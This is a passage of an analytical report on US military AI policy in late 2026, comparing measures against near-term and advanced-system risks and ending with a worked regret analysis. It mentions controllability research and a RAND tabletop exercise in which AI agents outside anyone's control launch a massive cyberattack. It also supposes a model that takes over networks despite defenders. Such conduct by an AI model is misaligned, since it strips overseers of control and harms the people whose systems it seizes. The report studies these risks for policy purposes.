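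It's also hard to tell how well the reviews work. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders don't know how often a review has stopped or changed a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

Some of the directive's terms are also unclear. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible if it hits something else. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the broader change of treating the whole "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.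 That could bring targeting software such as Maven under the same reviews.

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. At the start of December there was still no public report of a new version. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, and an earlier law requires it to brief Congress within 30 days of any change. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul.

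Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command that will use many of these weapons. Vincent reports that it should reach initial operations by 1 October 2027. If the update is much delayed, the command will have to plan under rules from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

Congress may write its own rules. The House draft of the 2027 defence act would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The stricter Senate draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses. Such a log could give analysts the error rates they now lack. Liang notes that the Senate draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the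 technology. Congress had not passed a final version by early December.

Rules like these can take effect within months. If they are too strict, they may delay a useful weapon or make it depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. If they are too loose, people may die in strikes for which no commander is clearly responsible. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules expire after one or two years, which would limit the damage from a mistake in either direction.

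### Human control of nuclear use

Leaders can lower the risk of accidental nuclear war by requiring that a person make any decision to launch. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov was able to question a false alarm because the Soviet system did not act on it automatically. A government can adopt this rule immediately. The rule would be a mistake if an enemy could kill a country's leaders before they ordered retaliation, but a state with hidden submarines has little need for an automatic response.

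In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement, not a treaty. A Biden-era framework also barred US agencies from using AI to remove human control over nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind that framework, along with its "associated guidance". The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex might.

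The Senate draft would write into law a ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It doesn't cover nuclear targeting, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The gap matters because a president might approve a launch based on a target list that software produced and staff barely checked.

### Crisis hotlines and UN talks

A hotline lets one government tell another that a machine fired without orders. Two states can set one up cheaply in months, and they lose almost nothing if they never need it. But it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, by then the American defence secretary, said the two militaries had agreed to set up channels to keep incidents from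 escalating.

The other side also has to believe the caller. It would help to agree in advance on what evidence to share, such as a log showing that a ship's defences were in automatic mode. Wargames could test whether such evidence is convincing.

Just Security traces United Nations talks on autonomous weapons to 2013, when the members of a treaty on conventional weapons agreed to discuss the subject. A formal group of government experts followed in 2016. Ten years after the talks began, the UN called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. The group was still discussing draft text in 2025, and in July 2026 Just Security judged that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because states define the weapons differently. The group also works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement.

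A treaty would be the slowest of the near-term policies, and it would put the states that kept to it at a disadvantage if others did not. Cheating would be easy to hide, since a change of orders or software can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one. Agreed definitions would be useful even without a ban, because governments would then know what their rivals were promising.

### Research and tests for more capable systems

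Reliability research aims to make AI systems do what their operators intend in conditions the designers did not foresee. It takes years, but it would still be worthwhile if advanced systems never arrive, because the same methods can improve today's systems. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritize this research. One aim is "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary.

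The order depends on funding from Congress. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum provides no funding and names no lead office for assurance, the work of making sure that AI is reliable and controllable.

Tests of frontier models measure what a new model could do, such as break into a network, before an armed force relies on it or an enemy gets hold of it. Testers can run an existing test in days, but they keep having to build harder ones, which can take months. Testing a model that proves harmless wastes little effort. Trusting a reassuring result from a test that was too easy is a more serious mistake.

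NSPM-11 ordered standard testing methods by early October and a plan that includes an AI test range for national security. Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published only draft guidance on automated tests of language models, and that the Pentagon relied on benchmarks from the companies that sold it the models. The 2026 defence act also requires a defence AI institute at a university, but it is for basic research and training. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for permanent testing centres at universities and federally funded laboratories.

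### Protecting model weights and restricting chips

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to develop it, and can try to remove its safeguards. Better security therefore slows the spread of dangerous capabilities to rivals and criminals. A company can tighten its passwords in days, but may need years to build defenses that withstand a foreign intelligence service. If the models prove less dangerous than feared, the company has still protected a valuable product, though the security measures may have slowed its researchers.

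*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes a provision that directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Another provision orders security standards for the Pentagon's AI contractors and requires officials to weigh the drawbacks of slowing development against the risks to national security. NSPM-11 adds voluntary partnerships with companies, in which the government may help vet staff, share intelligence about threats and stage mock attacks.

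Chip controls are meant to limit how much computing power a rival has for training and running models. A licensing rule can take effect within weeks, but its main effect comes later because the rival keeps the chips it already has. If the risk assessment behind the controls was wrong, American companies will have lost sales and the rival will have had more reason to build its own chip industry. The controls are also less effective against a rival that learns to train good models with fewer chips.

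American policy has been inconsistent. In February 2026 Kraus noted that the Trump administration was working to approve sales of powerful AI chips to China while Congress cut other technological ties. But according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule has since 19 November required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to get around import limits.

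### Planned responses and the AI Futures Steering Committee

A warning indicator reduces risk only if someone acts on it. A government can decide in advance who will act, what they will do and how quickly. For example, if a model repeatedly takes over unfamiliar networks while skilled defenders try to stop it, a defence ministry might disconnect its most important systems from the internet within 48 hours. Planning takes a few months, and the plan costs almost nothing until the indicator appears. A false alarm would mean carrying out the response unnecessarily, so it makes sense to begin with steps that are easy to reverse.

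In the United States, the natural place to plan such responses is the AI Futures Steering Committee. The law, as given by AGORA, puts the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. The committee must forecast the path towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), study how rivals might use it, and assess whether commanders could override it. The law calls for a strategy with "measurable goals" but not for named events that would trigger action. According to Kraus, an earlier draft defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed people "across most cognitive tasks". The law lacks that definition, so the committee will have to decide what counts as AGI.

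The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it had done so, though the law does not require an announcement. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and only has to meet once every three months, so it may have met just three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. It will then continue for another 11 months with no other report due. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress use letters and hearings to make it spend that time putting its findings into practice. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans.

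The committee takes up only a little of some senior officials' time, so little is wasted if AGI is decades away. But if AGI arrives soon, the committee's report will not be enough without resources to act on it.

### Proposals to pace or limit development

In November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies proposed slowing development itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called for laws that require risk assessments and outside tests and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

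Such rules would allow time for testing and defence. A company that made two large advances in a year would lose four to six months of help from its newest models, which is a serious drawback if those models are safe. Rivals who ignored the rules might also catch up. The proposals need not slow military adoption, because an armed force could start using a new model while the company was still waiting to use it for research.

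How long the proposed limits would delay dangerous capabilities is uncertain. Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The limits would also need a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that this misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. None of these proposals is law yet.

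### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it produce AI strong enough to dominate other states. The sabotage could range from a cyberattack on the training run to a missile strike on the data centre. Since every state can expect this response, the paper argues, none should attempt such a project. It calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make the situation more stable, it recommends that governments explain what would provoke them to attack and build data centres far from cities.

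The idea would need little new hardware, and supporters can argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak, because a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, while this policy would require a state to strike first against a project that had not yet harmed anyone. The owner of the data centre might also have nuclear weapons. A strike might delay the rival by only a few months if it had kept copies of the model elsewhere.

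A further problem, which Jason Ross Arnold raised in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states may not be able to see how close a rival is to superintelligence. Suppose a rival does 20 large training runs and only one is dangerous. If spies recognise the dangerous run 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm over each of the others 10 per cent of the time, they will raise an average of 1.9 false alarms and 0.8 true ones. About 70 per cent of alarms would be false, and each could start a war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that the alternatives are worse.

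No government has publicly adopted the doctrine. Of the policies in this section, it would do the most harm if it went wrong, so it makes sense to start with the parts that help even if the theory fails, such as better intelligence and clear communication between rivals.

### The case for speed

Most of these policies cause delays, which the Pentagon's leaders regard as a danger in itself. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Kraus quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making AI pursue the goals its operators intend.

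Besides the 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models, the strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI down unless it is set by law. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) describes seven leading projects whose managers must show progress every month. Each service and command also had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow those seven.

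The reasoning begins with competition, because an armed force fights with the equipment it has when war starts, and an enemy will not wait for American testing to finish. Accident records omit people who die because a better tool was still awaiting approval, so officials can easily overlook them. Air University reports that Hegseth therefore told staff to treat slow testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

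There is strong evidence that the old system was too slow. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that its removal of barriers was overdue. They write that officials can take 12 to 18 months to certify a system as secure enough for a government network, while companies update their models every few months. A version may therefore be outdated by the time officials certify it. In a survey of Pentagon decision-makers in mid-2026, none reported a wait of less than six months.

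Militaries also learn things from early use that they would miss in tests. Ukrainian units improve their drones quickly because they try them in battle and drop the ones that fail. Staff who work with a model every day may find its weaknesses sooner than a small test office could, and it is better to find them before a major war.

NSPM-11 made much of this approach presidential policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* argues that AI can protect troops and allow precise operations that harm fewer civilians. The memorandum is also meant to stop suppliers from withdrawing a tool that troops rely on. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the memorandum orders agencies to use several suppliers, ensure that no company can disable or alter a system without approval, and end contracts with companies that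 repeatedly act against the policy. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies supplying frontier models for its most secret networks from one to eight.

The memorandum allows for caution. One of its four main aims is assurance, and it calls for rigorous testing. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change.

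### Replies to the case for speed

Critics accept much of this argument but doubt that removing checks produces useful systems. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading projects and, as of August, had not explained why. Kane and Chaudhry blame shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and testers, which no board can fix by waiving a rule. They want the Pentagon to add a leading project to build up these resources, with its own budget and two years to show results.

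They also separate two checks that the strategy treats alike. A security review assesses whether a model would endanger the network that hosts it. They would speed this up by approving models provisionally and then monitoring them continuously. A capability test shows whether the model does its job and how it fails, and they would keep that test compulsory. They expect operators to distrust and avoid an untested model, so skipping the test could slow adoption.

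*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, objects that the strategy presents speed and oversight as opposing choices and turns basic safeguards into exceptions that officials can negotiate away. It adds that the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of models moves responsibility for managing risk from the company to the government. That shift makes the cuts to the government's own testers more serious. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) separately complains that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

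Whether a test is worth the delay depends partly on how long it takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a test delays a targeting tool by six months, and that the tool would have saved one life a month. The tool has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 100 people, and testers would find the fault 70 per cent of the time. The delay would lead to six deaths and the test would prevent seven on average (0.10 × 0.70 × 100), so the test is barely worth doing. An equally good test that took one month would lead to one death and still prevent seven on average.

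Hegseth's complaint about slow testing is therefore reasonable, but the best answer in this example is a faster test, which would probably need more testers. If the chance of a fault were only 1 per cent, even the one-month test would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The strategy's claim that delay is the greater risk could be true of only some tools, and officials cannot tell which without evidence about how often the tools fail. GAO notes that problems found during testing have contributed to delays in weapons programmes. Some of that time was spent fixing real faults.

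The argument for learning through use is strongest where mistakes are easy to reverse. A Ukrainian unit can throw away a bad drone and a clerk can rewrite a bad summary, but nobody can take back a strike on a school or a missile fired in a crisis. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". The 30-day rule makes sense for the clerk's software, but a model that helps choose targets should have to pass an independent test before anyone uses it, however new it is.

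### The two sets of policies compared

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Policy | Time to take effect | Cost if the assessment was wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near-term risk** | | | |
| Independent testing | Weeks for software, years for aircraft | Some delay and money | Test office cut; section 1533 team not set up by August |
| Operator training | Days to weeks | Low, unless a poor course creates false confidence | Curriculum was due in October |
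| Rules on autonomous weapons | Months | Late or easily jammed weapons | No public sign of the new Directive 3000.09 |
| Human control of nuclear use | Immediate | Low for states with secure submarines | US–China statement; ban in Senate draft |
| Crisis hotlines | Months | Very low | US and China agreed on channels in 2025 |
| UN talks | Decades | High if rivals cheat | No treaty by July |
| **Advanced-system risk** | | | |
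| Reliability research | Years | Low, as it also improves current systems | Ordered, with no dedicated money |
| Frontier model tests | Days to months | Low | Standard methods were due in October |
| Protection of weights | Days to years | Slower research | Congress has ordered guidance and standards |
| Chip controls | Weeks, with most of the effect later | Lost sales, a stronger rival industry | New licensing rule since November |
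| Indicators with planned responses | Months | Low until a false alarm | Not required by law |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | About a year | Officials' time | Report due 31 January 2027 |
| Pacing development | Months to years | Delayed benefits, lost lead | Proposals only |
| Threatened sabotage | Immediate as a threat | Possibly war | No government has publicly adopted it |

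## Dividing money and attention between the two

A defence ministry has a fixed budget and few people who understand AI, so work on one kind of risk can take money and staff from work on the other. Some researchers want governments to deal with present systems first, some want them to prepare for advanced AI now, and others look for measures that help with both. They disagree about probabilities, what counts as evidence, and who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

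### The case for present systems first

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that fear of future AI is making today's military AI more dangerous. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation.

Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought experts should determine the size of a risk and society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West say that governments have agreed on no such limit for AI, and that AI companies and safety organisations have instead set their own standards, citing a race with China and speculative dangers from future systems as justification.

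Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" because familiar terms take on weaker meanings. A safety case is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. They complain that AI developers now use the term for claims about models in general, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe, without giving a number. Established engineering standards do give numbers. At the lowest of four safety integrity levels, a protective system may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01 per cent.

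Their best argument is that tests need to be specific. An aviation regulator certifies a particular design of aircraft because no test could certify aircraft in general. A high score on general puzzles is poor evidence that a model can choose targets. The 2024 Maven test had a similar weakness as evidence about the strikes in Iran.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they describe worries about what models could do as speculative and unverifiable. The UK AI Security Institute has since measured how well models break into simulated networks. People who defend military networks need to know the results, although the tests do not show whether any military system is safe.

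In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) say they think autonomous weapons deserve more attention than AGI because the danger requires fewer assumptions about future technology. Leaders lose public support when their soldiers die, and using machines reduces those deaths. A strong state could therefore attack a weak one and lose less public support, and equal powers might start more small clashes that could spread.

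This danger grows as the weapons improve, even if the weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, so engineers cannot remove it by fixing errors. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield and to publish what their weapons can do and where they have deployed them.

Their argument also relies on a forecast, though a more modest one than the arrival of AGI. They cited the Pentagon's Replicator programme as promising a drastic shift towards autonomous forces within a few years, but it fell far short of its target. Individual autonomous weapons are a near-term risk, but most of the barriers to fielding an army that fights mostly with machines remain.

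### The case for preparing now

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Chorev and Predd point out that national security leaders rarely get to choose their priorities. The attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to change their strategy this decade, whether those leaders are optimistic or sceptical about AI. They do not claim to know how the technology will develop.

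RAND has tried to find out what such leaders would need. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which 10 to 16 people play senior members of the US National Security Council. The players first face a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible.

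RAND ran this scenario four times with different players. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the responses suited to China, to terrorists and to a rogue AI were incompatible. A government that guessed wrong might retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

The players wished they had had three things before the crisis: a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, backup systems and secure communications for essential services, and a detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. All three would also help against an ordinary attack by a foreign state. The exercise suggests what officials would find missing if something like it happened, but it is no evidence that AI agents are likely to attack, because the organisers wrote the attack into the story.

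CNAS (2025) argues more generally that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes even though nobody knows whether AGI is possible or whether people could control it. This reasoning sets no limit on spending, since it would justify preparing for any disaster that nobody can rule out. Officials who accept it still have to ask how likely the disaster is, how much a given precaution would help and what else the money could buy.

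### The case for working on both

Harm from present systems might also make a later catastrophe more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the concept of a risk factor, a condition that is not itself a catastrophe but raises the chance of one or weakens the response to it. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push states to build or use weapons of mass destruction.

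Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea to competition over AI. Even without AGI, states that feel they are in a race may cooperate less, skip safety precautions, pay for more autonomous weapons and neglect other dangers. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, easing that competition now also lowers the risk from advanced systems. But they present the link as a hypothesis and do not estimate its strength, so an analyst cannot assume that every near-term improvement makes a later disaster less likely.

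Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, look at the politics. They borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it describes people who support the same rule for different reasons. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights made such an agreement. These agreements are suited to urgent practical problems where the underlying argument will not end soon.

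Stix and Maas name military AI as one area where people who disagree about when AGI will arrive could still support the same policy. For example, one official might support a log of every failure by an autonomous weapon because it would protect civilians today, while another might support it because the records would help people control more capable weapons later.

Stix and Maas think that a united group of experts has more influence than a divided one. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and built links with officials and with Soviet scientists. Their work contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, however, argued bitterly in public in 2003 and may have lost a chance to shape policy. These cases illustrate the claim but cannot prove it, because Stix and Maas did not count how often united groups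 failed or divided ones succeeded.

They also warn that an agreement may collapse when the technology changes, or may end a debate that would have led to a better policy. It may also produce only vague principles such as "responsible AI", which almost anyone can endorse, instead of commitments that require real work, such as a ministry's promise to run 3,000 trials of each targeting model before using it.

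### Danzig's warning about waiting

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, has warned defence officials against using AGI as a reason to put off present work. He gave two examples in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025. When nuclear weapons arrived, some people thought strong conventional forces were no longer necessary, then found that smaller conflicts still required them. In the 1990s, Danzig wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, but some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg told them such a vaccine was a fantasy.

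A ministry would make the same mistake if it left known flaws in its software because a future AI might rewrite all of it. Danzig argued that AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, so whoever acts first gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". The attacks of autumn 2026 support his argument, since they exploited weaknesses that a ministry could have fixed without AGI.

Danzig saw the Pentagon shift its attention between immediate emergencies, such as sending munitions to Ukraine, and technologies decades away. He wanted it to plan for changes that come "month-to-month or year-to-year". His interviewer Teddy Collins, who had helped write the Biden administration's AI memorandum, described another mistake. Officials told him that AI might make one of their procedures 30 per cent faster within 18 months, but overlooked the possibility that it could change much more.

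Danzig proposed building expertise in government, teaching senior officers the basics of AI, and working more closely with AI companies. A ministry that did this could deal better with whatever AI developments come, so his emphasis on the present is compatible with preparing for advanced systems.

### Does talk of distant danger distract people?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The UK House of Lords also warned that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In reply to the *Nature* editorial, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. People could care about both, but the critics'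 claim that concern about one distracts from the other in practice needs evidence.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of distant dangers distracts people from immediate ones. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, randomly dividing participants into groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. If the claim is right, those who read about the threat to humanity should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

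The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

In the second experiment, however, the headlines about catastrophe lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses, and there was no such drop in the third experiment, which had more participants. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few striking results should appear by chance. The drop was therefore probably a fluke, though a small effect remains possible.

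The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiment that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiment does not show how institutions divide their spending, because participants did not have to trade one risk off against the other. Someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a ministry that hires an engineer to study AGI cannot spend that salary on someone who tests drones. The participants were also members of the public who had read five headlines, whereas officials hear the same arguments for years from colleagues, companies and legislators. A closer test would have defence officials divide a fixed budget after reading about one kind of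 risk or the other. Researchers could also compare the real budgets of similar agencies before and after one of them began working on advanced AI.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, checked step by step the argument that concern about existential risk distracts institutions from present harms. They note that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes while vetoing a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, and that funding for AI ethics organisations continued as talk of extinction grew. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs remain. The paper's examples concern civilian policy, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on advanced AI.

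In defence, the most visible loss to near-term safety work is the cut to the Pentagon's testing office. The AI Futures Steering Committee cannot have caused it, because the cut came seven months before Congress ordered the committee's creation. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that claims about powerful future AI feed the sense of a race, which then becomes the excuse for less testing. This explanation is more plausible than direct competition for money, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiment did not test it.

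### Where policies collide

Fielding a new weapon quickly may deter a rival from attacking. It may also convince the rival that it is falling behind, so it rushes out its own weapons with less testing. Whether the gain is worth the danger depends partly on how long the lead lasts.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safeguards. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If an air force skips a test to gain a six-month lead and then keeps the weapon in service for ten years, the weapon could carry a hidden fault for twenty times as long as the lead lasted.

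However, Abiri's figures describe models rather than armed forces. Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity suggests that a country which learns to use AI throughout its forces could keep an advantage much longer than a company keeps the best model. The case against haste is therefore strongest for a weapon that a rival can copy within months and whose faults could kill people or start a war.

Officials should also check whether the rival is racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the American story of a race may misrepresent China's priorities, and that it is crowding out useful policy and undermining cooperation. Some people who promote the story are sincere, while others want contracts or looser regulation.

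Deploying defensive AI quickly can help with both near-term and advanced risks. A ministry that uses AI to fix flaws in its software before an enemy finds them becomes harder to attack now and better prepared for more capable attackers. A rival also has less to fear from this than from a new strike weapon, although the same tools could help the ministry find flaws in the rival's networks.

Protecting soldiers may also conflict with preventing wars. A ministry can save its own troops by replacing them with machines, but if Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right, its government will then find it easier to go to war. They propose keeping people on the battlefield, which means accepting some deaths now in the hope of fewer wars later. A minister would find that hard to explain to a soldier's family, particularly as nobody has measured how many wars it would prevent.

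Restrictions on technology divide people who worry about different risks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that limiting AI hardware and software is a futile way to stop autonomous weapons from spreading, and Russian drones that run on $100 computers support this view. Controls on advanced chips make more sense for slowing the training of frontier models, which takes far more computing power, and could partly work there. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also fear that governments will extend such restrictions to civilian research.

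Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, wants to pursue export controls, faster military adoption of AI, and diplomacy with China at the same time. He thinks the United States may have only three years to act, which would leave little time to try them one after another. But China may be less willing to talk while the United States restricts chip exports and speeds up its own military AI. A government following the plan would need to decide in advance which policy to give up if they conflicted.

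### Measures that serve both

In *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND asks which "no regret" investments would benefit society today even if a new risk never appears. Backup communications for a power grid are a good candidate because they would help during a storm, a criminal attack or the crisis in RAND's exercise. Other candidates are the failure log that two officials might support for different reasons and a hotline between rival militaries.

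Testing capacity can also serve both purposes, but only if the staff have both sets of skills. An engineer who measures whether a model can break into a network doesn't learn whether tired officers notice its mistakes in a target list. A ministry could hire twenty "AI testers" to do the network tests and still have nobody to study how officers use the model.

The phrase "no regret" also leaves out what else the money could have bought. If the ministry buys backup communications for what it would have cost to test ten targeting tools, and one of the untested tools causes a disaster, it will have reason to regret its choice. Decision theorists use "regret" in a sense that accounts for such forgone alternatives.

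### A ten-year choice with numbers

Suppose a defence ministry can fund only one of three programmes over the next ten years. Without any of them, near-term systems will cause losses of 100, and there is a probability p that an advanced system will cause a single loss of 1,000. The numbers are invented, and the units could be lives, money or some combination.

- Programme A improves present systems and cuts near-term losses by 30 per cent.
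- Programme B prepares for advanced systems and cuts the loss from a disaster by 40 per cent.
- Programme C builds testing capacity, which cuts near-term losses by 20 per cent and the loss from a disaster by 15 per cent.

The expected benefit of each programme is the average loss it prevents:

A = 30, B = 400p and C = 20 + 150p

Programmes A and B are equally good when 400p equals 30, or p = 7.5 per cent. A is better than B at lower values of p and worse at higher ones. Programme C is the best of the three only when p is between about 6.7 and 8 per cent. A ministry that knew p exactly would therefore usually choose one of the specialised programmes.

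In practice the ministry will not know p. Suppose its advisers agree only that p is between 2 and 12 per cent. The ministry can then compare the programmes by their regret, which is how much more benefit the best programme would have given than the one it chose. If it picks B and p turns out to be 2 per cent, it gets a benefit of 8 when A would have given 30, so its regret is 22.

| Programme | Benefit at p = 2% | Regret | Benefit at p = 12% | Regret | Largest regret |
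|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: present systems | 30 | 0 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| B: advanced systems | 8 | 22 | 48 | 0 | 22 |
| C: testing capacity | 23 | 7 | 38 | 10 | 10 |

Programme C has the smallest maximum regret. It is not the best choice at either end of the range, but it is never more than 10 behind the best. This makes it attractive to a ministry whose advisers cannot agree, or to a committee whose two sides would veto each other's favourites.

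The answer depends on the range chosen for p. Programme A would have the smallest maximum regret if the advisers could agree that p was no higher than 9 per cent, and programme B would if they thought it might be 17 per cent or more. An adviser who wants money for advanced risks can therefore change the result by arguing for a higher upper limit, so the ministry should ask for the reasons behind both ends of the range. It should also check that the estimates refer to the right event. For example, the practitioners' estimates of the chance that AI will operate outside human control are not values for p, because many such events would cause far less damage than 1,000.

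The ministry may also be able to divide its money. If benefits were proportional to spending, putting 55 per cent into A and 45 per cent into B would give a maximum regret of 9.9, almost the same as C's. Putting 88 per cent into C and 12 per cent into B would lower it to 8.8. The ministry could therefore hedge without shared measures, by splitting its money between A and B. In this example, though, the shared measures in C do nearly as well as that split when p is high, and better when p is low.

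### The cost of starting late

A minister might prefer to fund programme A now and turn to B if the danger grows. This works only if B can still achieve something later. Reliability research and training people to do it both take years. Suppose a late start means B cuts the loss from a disaster by 5 per cent instead of 40. At p = 5 per cent, its benefit falls from 20 to 2.5.

At that probability the ministry would have been right to prefer A, which gives 30 either way. But if the estimate later rises to 12 per cent, a late start on B is worth only 6, whereas an early start would have been worth 48. A late start would match A only if p reached 60 per cent.

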